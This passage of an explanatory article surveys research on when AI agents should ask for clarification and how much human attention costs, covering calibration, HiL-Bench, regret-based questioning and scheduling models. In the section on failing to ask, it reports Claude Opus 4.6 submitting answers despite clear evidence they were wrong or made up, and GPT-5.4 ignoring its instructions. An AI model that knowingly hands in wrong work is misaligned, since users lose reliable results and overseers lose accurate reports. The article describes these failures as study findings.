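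An agent can correct for overconfidence if it knows how overconfident it usually is. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the GPT model's estimates to fit the actual results, the average gap between stated and observed success fell from 42 points to 1. But rescaling can't show which tasks will fail. In random pairs of one success and one failure, the estimate from the finished code was higher for the success only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, and guessing would give 50%. A rescaled estimate would therefore be close to 35% for almost every task, which is accurate on average but gives little help in deciding when to ask.

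Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs made it less overconfident. For the GPT model, this lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad code. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered them more for bad code, as a useful warning should, but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. These reviews also cost more, at $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

All three models have since been replaced, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (August 2026) reports similar problems. In its tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat an estimate based only on the number of steps taken. Even accurate estimates for each step don't determine how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must go right, and the agent correctly gives each a 90% chance of success. If errors occur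 independently, the whole task succeeds 35% of the time. If all the errors fall in the same runs, it succeeds 90% of the time.

Pathak and Krishna's robot study found that how a prompt is written can change how unsure a model appears. They tested six open models that take images as input, and let them answer that the cause of a failure could not be determined. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type that they checked, moving this option from the end of the list to the beginning cut its use from at least 78% to at most 6%. How often the models asked questions also barely changed when the penalty for asking was four times as high. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated penalties, not on the model's confidence.

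For Ruth's agent, this could mean recording how often its guesses about refunds, locations and travel times are wrong, and using those error rates in the rule. The rates wouldn't account for anything unusual about a particular trip, but they would at least reflect the agent's actual mistakes.

### An unclear request or a difficult task

Low confidence doesn't always call for a question. An agent may expect to fail because the request is unclear or because the work is hard, and the person can usually help only when the request is unclear. The estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected combine both causes, so a designer shouldn't use them directly to decide whether the agent should ask or act.

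In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent score its confidence in the next action and how incomplete the request seems at every step. If the incompleteness score reaches a set threshold, the harness sends the person a question instead of carrying out the action. Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked important information.

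Matsnev scored the agents with F1, which combines precision (the share of clarification requests made on incomplete tasks) and recall (the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked). On the household tasks, the method's average F1 was 73% higher than that of agents that reported a single confidence value, and 36% higher than that of agents that also kept a record of their earlier confidence. The method did best with all five models on the shopping tasks and with four of the five on the household tasks.

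These scores depend on what share of requests are incomplete. Suppose an agent asks about 80% of incomplete requests and 20% of complete ones. If half of all requests are incomplete, 80% of its questions are justified. If only one in ten is incomplete, 31% are justified, even though the agent behaves the same way. A threshold that works well in Matsnev's tests could therefore produce too many questions in ordinary use.

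### HiL-Bench: finding gaps during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether agents notice, while they work, that they need help. Half of its 300 tasks are changes to software, and half are questions to answer from a database. People edited each task to create three to five gaps, 1,131 in total. Information is missing in 42% of the gaps, the request is ambiguous in 36%, and two instructions contradict each other in 22%. In one database task, the agent must find the number of "quick pit stops" but isn't told how short a stop must be to count as quick.

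The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with a list of the gaps. If the question clearly targets one of them, the agent receives the missing information. Otherwise, it receives the reply "irrelevant question".

Many of the gaps show up only once the agent starts exploring. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the database, and 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

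Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1. Precision is the share of questions that target a real gap, recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent resolves four of them with 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that asks four questions and resolves three of the gaps has 60% recall and 75% precision, so it scores 66.7%.

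Ask-F1 penalizes agents that ask too many questions, but it doesn't account for how burdensome each question is or how serious each mistake is. When mistakes are serious, the agent with the lower score can be the better one. For example, an agent that asks twelve questions and resolves all five gaps scores 58.8%, less than the agent that asked four. But if each question takes 5 minutes and each unresolved gap wastes 60, the first agent uses up 60 minutes in total, while the second, with four questions and two remaining gaps, uses up 140.

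The table shows the results for four models. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved (recall) | Questions on target (precision) | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
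| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |

The drop is large partly because one unresolved gap fails the whole task, as one unmet requirement does in *SWE-Clar*. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, independently of the others, it resolves all four in only 14% of runs and fails the other 86%.

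The tool is also stricter than a helpful colleague. In a check against human judgments, it recognized 91% of the relevant questions and rejected the rest. If a question covers two gaps, the tool fills only one, although a person would probably fill both.

### Different ways of failing to ask

The GPT models asked the fewest questions, between 1.0 and 1.8 per task. More than half of these were on target, so the main problem was that the models rarely detected missing information. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to find badges for mentorship but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another, it used a database column despite being told in its instructions that the column did not exist.

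Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad for the tool to answer. The answers it did get seem to have helped it act. Without the tool, 56% of its tool-use failures on these tasks happened because it never took the decisive action, such as running the query. With the tool, that share fell to 18%, and most of the remaining failures came from taking the right kind of action with the wrong details.

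Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. On the database tasks, Trinh and colleagues identified 20 runs with the tool in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In 8 of them, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong. An agent like this might need a rule for handling its doubts more than better detection of gaps. For example, the harness could reject a final answer while the agent's notes list an unresolved problem.

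### How newer models compare

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 59.0%. These figures appear to be the share of all 300 tasks that the agent solved in at least one of three runs.

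The leaderboard isn't directly comparable with the April results, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on it but solved 24% of the tasks in the original test. On the leaderboard itself, Claude Fable 5.2 scores twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6. Better coding alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the older models solved between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the tasks when they had full information. The newer models are probably finding more of the gaps or making better use of the answers. However, the percentage of tasks solved doesn't show how many questions the models asked, and a model could improve its score by asking far more often than a person would want.

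### Gaps that matter and gaps that don't

Trinh and colleagues conclude that judgment about when to ask, not ability, limits agents. Their results support this for one kind of gap, information that an agent needs and can get only by asking. They rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing, searching the files or using a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection. Every gap also had to make a correct solution impossible, and they kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking.

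Under the ask-or-act rule, asking is right for every gap in HiL-Bench, because a guess is almost certain to be wrong and a wrong guess makes the agent fail the whole task. The agent only has to notice the gap. In ordinary work, it also has to decide whether a gap is worth asking about, because many missing details have a sensible default and others make no difference to the result.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (November 2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave agents 43 planning problems, such as assigning rides to vehicles. A simulated human operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records, some of which don't affect the best plan. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline sounds just as important but has no effect on it.

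Because these problems have a best solution that a program can calculate, Tang and colleagues can put a number on what it costs not to know a fact:

regret = the smallest possible value, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

If one plan is best in both cases, the regret is 0 and the agent has no reason to ask. A fact can affect the outcome without creating any regret. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so knowing the price earlier would not have saved any money.

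The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows. The regret for vehicle 1's deadline falls from 0.353 when the agent has only its records to 0.007 when it knows all the other hidden facts, while the regret for a limit on the length of each ride rises from 0 to 0.141. An agent should therefore reconsider its next question after each answer instead of following a fixed list.

The four models that Tang and colleagues tested were not very selective. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32% to 41% of the similar facts that didn't. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts at the start.

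The operator answers only questions about a specific vehicle, person or other object, so "Any other constraints?" gets no useful reply. A real dispatcher would probably answer that question, so facts are harder to discover in the test than in practice. This doesn't explain why the agents asked so often about facts that made no difference. Before asking about vehicle 2's deadline, an agent could check whether it matters by solving the problem with an earlier and a later deadline and seeing whether the plan changes, and Ruth's agent could do the same with her breakfast.

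### Training agents to ask better questions

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask for help. In this method, a model tries tasks repeatedly and becomes more likely to repeat behavior that earns a reward. Each question about a gap earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end, the model also earned points equal to the share of gaps it had asked about, so asking about four out of five added 0.8.

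This reward is closer to the ask-or-act rule than Ask-F1 is. The agent that asks twelve questions and resolves all five gaps earns 1.8 points, while the agent that asks four and resolves three earns 1.4, so training favors the agent that also wasted less time in the earlier calculation. With five gaps, resolving one more earns 0.5 points, enough to offset five useless questions. If an unresolved gap wastes 60 minutes and a question takes 5, resolving one more gap would save enough time to offset eleven. A designer could change the rewards to match the time that gaps and questions take in a particular job.

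After the model was trained on 120 tasks, it asked more accurate questions, found more of the gaps, and solved more of the tasks it had not seen. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and one trained only on software tasks improved on database tasks. This suggests that the models learned something general about recognizing when they need help. However, each test used only 30 tasks, and every gap in them involved information the model needed. The training never rewarded the model for leaving a harmless gap alone, so it might ask too many questions in everyday work.

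A good question must also be one the person can answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions about incomplete bug reports before a separate coding agent starts work. The training rewarded questions about information that matters for solving the problem and that a user is likely to have. Someone reporting a bug can usually say which web address appears in the error message, but probably not what state the program's memory cache was in.

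The coding agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs with CLARITI's questions, the same as with questions from GPT-5, a far larger model from 2025. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, and GPT-5 asked 5.1. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that further questions often did not improve the result and sometimes made it worse, because the extra answers added irrelevant material to the agent's input. GPT-5 also simulated the user, and the researchers counted a question as answerable if the complete bug report contained the answer. Real users might know more or less than the complete report contains.

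M R and colleagues tested a trained model with people on image generation, where a request such as "a family having breakfast" leaves out almost everything about the picture. They hid some of the details in very detailed descriptions and trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the final description. Some simulated users ran out of patience after an unknown number of questions, which encouraged the model to ask the most useful ones early.

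In a study, 76 people tried to reproduce a reference image over 456 sessions, with help from either the trained model or the original one. With the trained model, they came significantly closer to the image, answered fewer questions and spent less time. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. But the participants had a finished image to copy, so the study doesn't show how the model would do with someone who, like Ruth, is still deciding.

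## When to ask, and the cost of human attention

The loss from a wrong guess and the burden of a question both change while the agent works, but the ask-or-act rule weighs them as if they were fixed. If Ruth's agent asks about refunds before it picks a hotel, it can use her answer straight away. If it asks after it has chosen a room and filled four days with places nearby, it has to redo much of the plan to use the same answer. The burden on Ruth also varies, because a question can reach her between two tasks or in the middle of a difficult one, and other agents may be waiting for her too.

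### Why an answer loses value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (May 2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express the effect of delay as a bound. VOI<sub>d</sub>(*t*), the value of information, is how much an answer about a missing detail *d* improves the result if it arrives at time *t*. The commitment, *C*<sub>d</sub>(*t*), is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on *d*. Then

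VOI<sub>d</sub>(*t*) ≤ VOI<sub>d</sub>(0) × (1 − *C*<sub>d</sub>(*t*))

Suppose knowing about refunds at the start would raise the chance of a usable plan by 40 percentage points. Once 60% of the agent's actions depend on a guess about refunds, learning the answer then can add at most 16 points. It may add less, because changing existing work takes effort and can introduce new errors.

Gulati and colleagues expected the commitment to grow faster for some missing details than for others. A missing goal, such as the kind of file the user wants, affects almost everything the agent does from the first step, while a missing input, such as the location of some data, affects only the steps that use the data. The agent may also find the missing input by searching for it.

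The bound assumes that the agent cannot undo its actions. That is true of a payment, but an agent can rewrite a draft itinerary, so a late answer may be worth more than the formula allows. The definition of commitment is also rough. If the agent's first action depends on the goal, *C* is already 1 and any later answer has no value under the formula, which the experiment below contradicts. The bound helps explain why delay hurts, but it is not a good way to calculate the size of the loss.

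### Answers at five points in the work

The experiment used 84 tasks with missing details and more than 6,000 runs. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with DeepSeek V3.2 added on one benchmark. They could not ask questions, so the harness supplied the missing detail in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format". It inserted this message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same model had needed with full instructions. In two other conditions, the agent received the detail at the start or never.

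The tasks came from the benchmarks MCP-Atlas (short jobs with online tools), SWE-Bench Pro (code repairs) and TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated firm). Each score in the table is the share of task-model combinations in which at least one of three runs succeeded. The number of combinations is in brackets.

| Missing detail | Never | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | From the start |
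|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal (18) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input (28) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal (21) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input (24) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal (65) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
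| TheAgentCompany, input (50) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

On MCP-Atlas, a message about the goal sent 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as full instructions, but by 70% it was no better than sending nothing. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", meaning CSV, but the models chose JSON, a format meant for programs. Halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions to switch to CSV. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format.

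Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information keeps its value until about halfway through a task, but the evidence is thin. The MCP-Atlas score is 0.36 when the information arrives at 30% or 50%, compared with 0.33 for no answer, a difference of about one combination in 28. The result for goal information is stronger but is also based on few cases. With a message at 10%, 14 of 18 combinations succeeded, compared with 9 of 18 at 30%.

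They also state that an answer after the midpoint does more harm than no answer. The MCP-Atlas input scores support this, but the SWE-Bench Pro results contradict it. On SWE-Bench Pro, goal information given 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, and late information about inputs and constraints helped too, probably because an agent can revise code until the tests run. The timing also varied less than the column headings suggest, because some of these repairs took a single action, and in those cases all five messages arrived at the same moment. On TheAgentCompany, the agents failed so often even with full instructions that timing could make little difference.

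Wasted work rose with delay on all three benchmarks. It was measured as the share of actions before the message that did not appear in runs with full instructions. On TheAgentCompany, this share rose from 0% when the message came at 10% to 21.7% when it came at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. These figures are upper limits because some of these actions were useful exploration.

The zero at 10% matters for an agent that does not yet know what to ask. Opening a browser and finding the right page are necessary whatever the user wants, so the agent can do both without guessing. HiL-Bench showed that agents discover many gaps only by exploring. An agent can therefore explore first and still ask in time, provided it asks before doing work that depends on a guess.

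### When models ask on their own

Gulati and colleagues also let models ask questions at any point in 300 sessions, 100 per model, on seven tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude. The researchers had warned all three models in the prompt that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it, so models without such a warning might ask less often.

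The researchers say GPT-5.2 asks too much. This is doubtful because every task lacked something, although an agent could succeed at some of them anyway. They also say the questions came too late when the goal was missing. The evidence for this comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, since on TheAgentCompany even a message supplying the goal at the 10% mark brought no improvement. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%, though the two models differ in many other ways.

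### What a question costs the person

In the examples so far, each question takes five minutes of Ruth's time. Research on interruptions suggests that the actual time depends heavily on what she is doing when the question arrives and what she does next.

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people, most of them German students, answer emails as a personnel manager. In two of three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question about every two minutes. Not counting the time spent on these questions, people finished the emails faster when interrupted, in about 20.5 minutes instead of 22.8, and made no more errors, though they wrote slightly less. Measuring output alone would have missed the effect on how they felt. On a 20-point scale, average stress rose from 6.9 to above 9, and frustration from 4.7 to about 6.5.

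People's speed did not differ significantly whether the supervisor asked about personnel matters or about hot dogs for the company party. An agent's question may therefore disrupt a person even when it concerns the work they are already doing.

Short, routine emails may be unusually easy to resume after an interruption. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* summarizes wider research finding that people typically take longer and make more errors on interrupted tasks, and often forget to return to them. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) cites similar evidence that programmers spend a lot of time rebuilding their understanding of the code after an interruption.

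Estimates of the time lost to an interruption range from under a second to many minutes. In a laboratory task described in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, people needed about half a second extra to resume. *Work interruptions of office workers* puts recovery from an email at several minutes. Much of the gap probably comes from what people do before they return to the task. A laboratory participant has nothing else to turn to. *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) describes a "chain of diversion" in offices, in which a person who leaves a task to answer an alert may go on to other programs before coming back. An agent's questions would add to the alerts office workers already get, which averaged 4.3 for email and 3.2 for instant messages an hour when Iqbal and Horvitz logged the computers of 27 colleagues for two weeks.

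*Counting the Wait* (2026) reports that interruptions at a natural break between subtasks reliably disrupt people less than interruptions partway through one. *Souffleur* (2026) notes in its review of the same literature that a warning beforehand also helps people resume their work sooner. Ruth's agent could show a small sign that it has a question and let her open the question when she finishes her paragraph.

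In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily and found that people waiting for an agent are not always free to answer questions. None of them could predict how long a run would take; one participant said it might end "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent to catch errors and felt they were wasting their time. Eleven sometimes switched to other work, which tended to absorb them for longer than they intended. The participants wanted help during the wait, but not through pop-ups.

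The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's own, which lists decisions the agent has made without asking. The person can read or ignore the list. In a study with 16 people, it helped participants notice details they had left out of their instructions, and they switched away less. Their mental workload also rose, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to the agent's current work. A list like this suits choices that are easy to reverse, but it would not protect Ruth from a non-refundable booking the agent makes while she is at lunch.

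### One person, several agents

Many developers start another agent while they wait. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft, eight of whom usually ran three coding sessions at once. Errors and requests for clarification needed the quickest response, but they were the signals the developers missed most consistently. Some returned to a session and found that it had been stuck on a question for some time, in which case asking early does not help.

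Long and colleagues built a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, summarizes each session and highlights any agent that needs an answer. Sixteen developers did one set of six small coding tasks with the tool and another set without it, in an order that varied between people. In 20 minutes they completed an average of 5.7 tasks with the tool and 4.2 without it, and at the busiest point they ran 3.3 agents instead of 2.3. The study cannot separate the effect of the highlighted questions from that of the planning. The developers did not have to review the code, and they did not feel significantly more in control of the agents with the tool.

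A display helps a person find the questions, but the agents still have to decide which ones to send. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models this as a scheduling problem. Each of several agents has a task with one missing requirement. In each period, an agent can search the records for the requirement, do work that does not depend on it, or wait. It can also send the person a question. The question stays open until the person answers it, but the agent can keep searching and withdraw it if it finds the answer first. The person is available in each period with probability *a* and answers at most one question at a time. Delays, searches, sent questions and answers all have a cost, and the aim is to minimize the total.

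An agent does not know whether the records contain what it needs. Let *p* be the probability that they do, and α the probability that a single search finds the answer if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)<sup>k</sup> / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)<sup>k</sup>)

The numerator is the probability that the answer exists, *k* searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that *k* searches fail, either because the answer doesn't exist or because they missed it. With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. After one failure the chance falls to 0.15/0.70 = 0.21, and after two to 0.075/0.55 = 0.14, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer doesn't exist.

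An agent with an open question and no other work should search again as long as

*q*(*k*) × (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*

where *c* is the cost of a search, η the cost of the person's answer, and *w* the cost of each period of delay. A successful search saves the person's effort and an average wait of 1/*a* periods. If *w* and η are both 1, the person is available half the time and a search costs 0.1, the agent should give up after five failures. Sending a question also has a cost, which determines when the agent should first ask. In this example, it should ask at once if sending costs 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if it costs 8.

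### Why other work can mean asking sooner

It seems natural that an agent with plenty to do can put off its question. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. Suppose that each period of delay, each question sent and each answer costs 1, and a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time. There is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and one search settles whether they do. The expected total costs are:

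| Agent's situation | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The agent with no other work should search, since it would otherwise sit idle. For the agent with other work, searching takes time away from that work. If it asks instead and the person is available, the answer arrives while it works, and it finishes in a single period. If the person is unavailable, the agent searches. The saving here is tiny, but the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's attention.

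For Ruth's agent, this means asking about the hotel first and looking up museum hours while it waits. The harness also has to let the agent keep working after it asks, but many simple designs stop the agent until the reply comes.

### Which question to answer first

Wang and colleagues show that when several questions are waiting, having the person answer the highest-scoring one first does not always give the best order, however the score combines a question's urgency with the chance that its agent will find the answer alone.

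In their counterexample, the person is always available and a single search shows whether the records contain the answer. Suppose agent A is preparing Ruth's supplier meeting. Each period of delay costs 4, and her records have a 75% chance of containing the answer it needs. For agent B, which is planning her trip, the figures are 1 and 10%. Agent C, which is choosing a birthday present, has a delay cost of 0.5, and only Ruth knows the answer. The table gives the lowest expected total cost for each first choice.

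| Questions waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 | 7.86 |

When only A and B are waiting, Ruth should answer A's urgent question first. When C is also waiting, she should answer B first, although nothing about A or B has changed. A will probably find its own answer while she helps B, and she can then turn to C. If she answered A first, B's search would probably fail, and both B and C would still need her. Any score that ranks A and B the same way in both cases is therefore wrong in one of them.

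An exact solution quickly becomes too large to compute as tasks are added, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation called the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It calculates the lowest cost of each task with the person to itself, *V*<sub>i</sub>, and of each pair of tasks that share the person, *V*<sub>ij</sub>. The difference is the price of sharing:

Δ<sub>ij</sub> = *V*<sub>ij</sub> − *V*<sub>i</sub> − *V*<sub>j</sub>

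If two tasks both need the person and have no other work, the less urgent one waits an extra 1/*a* periods, where *a* is the fraction of the time the person is available. If the tasks have delay costs of 4 and 1 per period and the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits 2 extra periods, which adds a cost of 1 × 2 = 2. The policy estimates the future cost of a set of tasks by adding the cost of each task on its own and the extra cost for each pair. In each period, it picks the actions with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future cost.

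On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the best possible. It was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order, but these are weak baselines. A simpler version, which makes the same calculation for each task but ignores the sharing, had a cost only about 1% higher than the full policy's. With a few agents, then, most of the benefit comes from choosing well between searching and asking for each one. Coordination matters more in larger groups, and with 48 tasks the full policy's saving over the simpler version reached 12%.

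### When answers or estimates are wrong

The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. In a trial with real language models, agents running GPT-6.1 Sol chose suppliers to meet an unstated delivery deadline. They recognized all 91 document packets that contained the deadline and rejected all 276 that contained only decoys, such as outdated drafts. But the researchers had written the documents so that a careful reader could tell the deadline from the decoys, and the person was played by a script that always gave the true deadline.

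A small change to the search condition shows how much this assumption can matter. If a record that the agent finds is wrong with probability *r*, and acting on it costs *L*, a successful search is worth *rL* less:

*q*(*k*) × (η + *w*/*a* − *rL*) > *c*

In the earlier example, the agent gave up after five failed searches. If one record in ten is outdated and a mistake carries a penalty of 10, it should give up after four. If three in ten are outdated, it should not search at all while its question is open. The model also excludes the option of acting on a guess and repairing the result later, which is often the least trouble for something like a museum visit.

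Wang and colleagues tested the assumption that the agents know the probabilities by giving the policy wrong values for *p*, α or *a* on 144 sets of four tasks. Its average cost rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74% above the best possible, but in the worst single case it was about 10% above. When the estimate of how often the person was available was too low, the version that ignores sharing did slightly better. A designer could estimate these values from records of past searches and replies, and should be most careful about availability.

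The model also differs from most people in how it treats availability. It draws the person's availability independently each period and has them handle one question at a time, whereas Ruth might ignore her agents all morning and then answer all their questions over coffee. Suppose each question takes her five minutes, four of which she spends getting back to her own work. Four separate questions then take 20 minutes, while four in one sitting take 8. Agents can save up questions while they have work that doesn't depend on the answers. Questions about the goal are poorly suited to this, because almost everything the agent does in the meantime may have to be redone.

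## When a person's involvement improves the result

Saving up questions for Ruth makes sense only if her answers improve the trip. Often they will, because she knows things the agent cannot find out. But a person can also overrule an agent that was right, or distract it from a good plan. Researchers compare the person and agent working together with each working alone to find out which happens more often.

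A pair shows complementarity when it does better than the better of the two alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual definition in terms of losses. With scores, where higher is better, it becomes

score of the pair > max(score of the person alone, score of the agent alone)

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites an experiment that shows why the comparison must include both the person and the AI. People worked on two tasks with an AI system that was equally accurate on both.

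| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Pair minus the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points |

On the hotel reviews, the pair scored 14 points higher than the person alone. Without an AI-alone condition, that would look like a success, although the AI made fewer mistakes by itself. Leaving out the person-alone condition can also mislead. If the pair had scored 77% on the birds, it would have beaten the AI by 4 points, but people would still have done better without the AI. The win rates in Collaborative Gym can't rule this out because they compare teams only with an autonomous agent.

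### Overruling the agent at the right moments

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out where a pair's advantage comes from. Suppose a doctor makes a diagnosis, sees the AI's diagnosis and then makes a final decision. If the doctor never rejects an answer that both gave, the pair can differ from the AI only where the doctor overrules it:

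pair's accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of cases rightly overruled − share wrongly overruled

A doctor and an AI together beat the AI alone if the doctor is right more often than wrong when overruling it. They beat the doctor alone if the doctor's original answer was wrong more often than right in the cases where the doctor deferred to the AI. Both conditions must hold for complementarity, in which the pair does better than either would alone.

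The researchers checked this against seven clinical studies, five of which used a simulated AI. In one, when radiologists examining knee scans kept their own diagnosis over the AI's, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. In a study of bowel examinations, doctors overruled the AI correctly 954 times and wrongly 251 times. Their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% on their own and 73% for the AI alone.

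Doctors working with an AI were more accurate than either alone in three of the seven studies, and in all three the doctors were slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the doctors were wrong more often than right when they overruled it. In each of those four studies, the doctors kept their original answer in at least two-thirds of the disagreements, and they would have done better by following the AI more often. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest that the doctors deferred too little.

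The condition nearly restates the result, so it can't predict which pairs will succeed, but it does show what to record. For example, Ruth's agent could log each time she changes its choice of hotel and whether she was glad of the change afterwards.

### What the averages show

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers, rather than generative models. The effect sizes are in standard deviations so that different measures of performance can be compared.

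| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – on tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| – on tasks that create something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |
| – when the person alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| – when the AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |

People did better with the AI's help than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain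 the last two rows.

Two later papers question how broadly the negative average applies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the negative average disappears when the analysis covers only studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined the same studies and found that in most of them, participants had no chance to find out when the AI was reliable. Human–AI pairs did somewhat better in studies where participants were told how their decisions had turned out, but the evidence is tentative.

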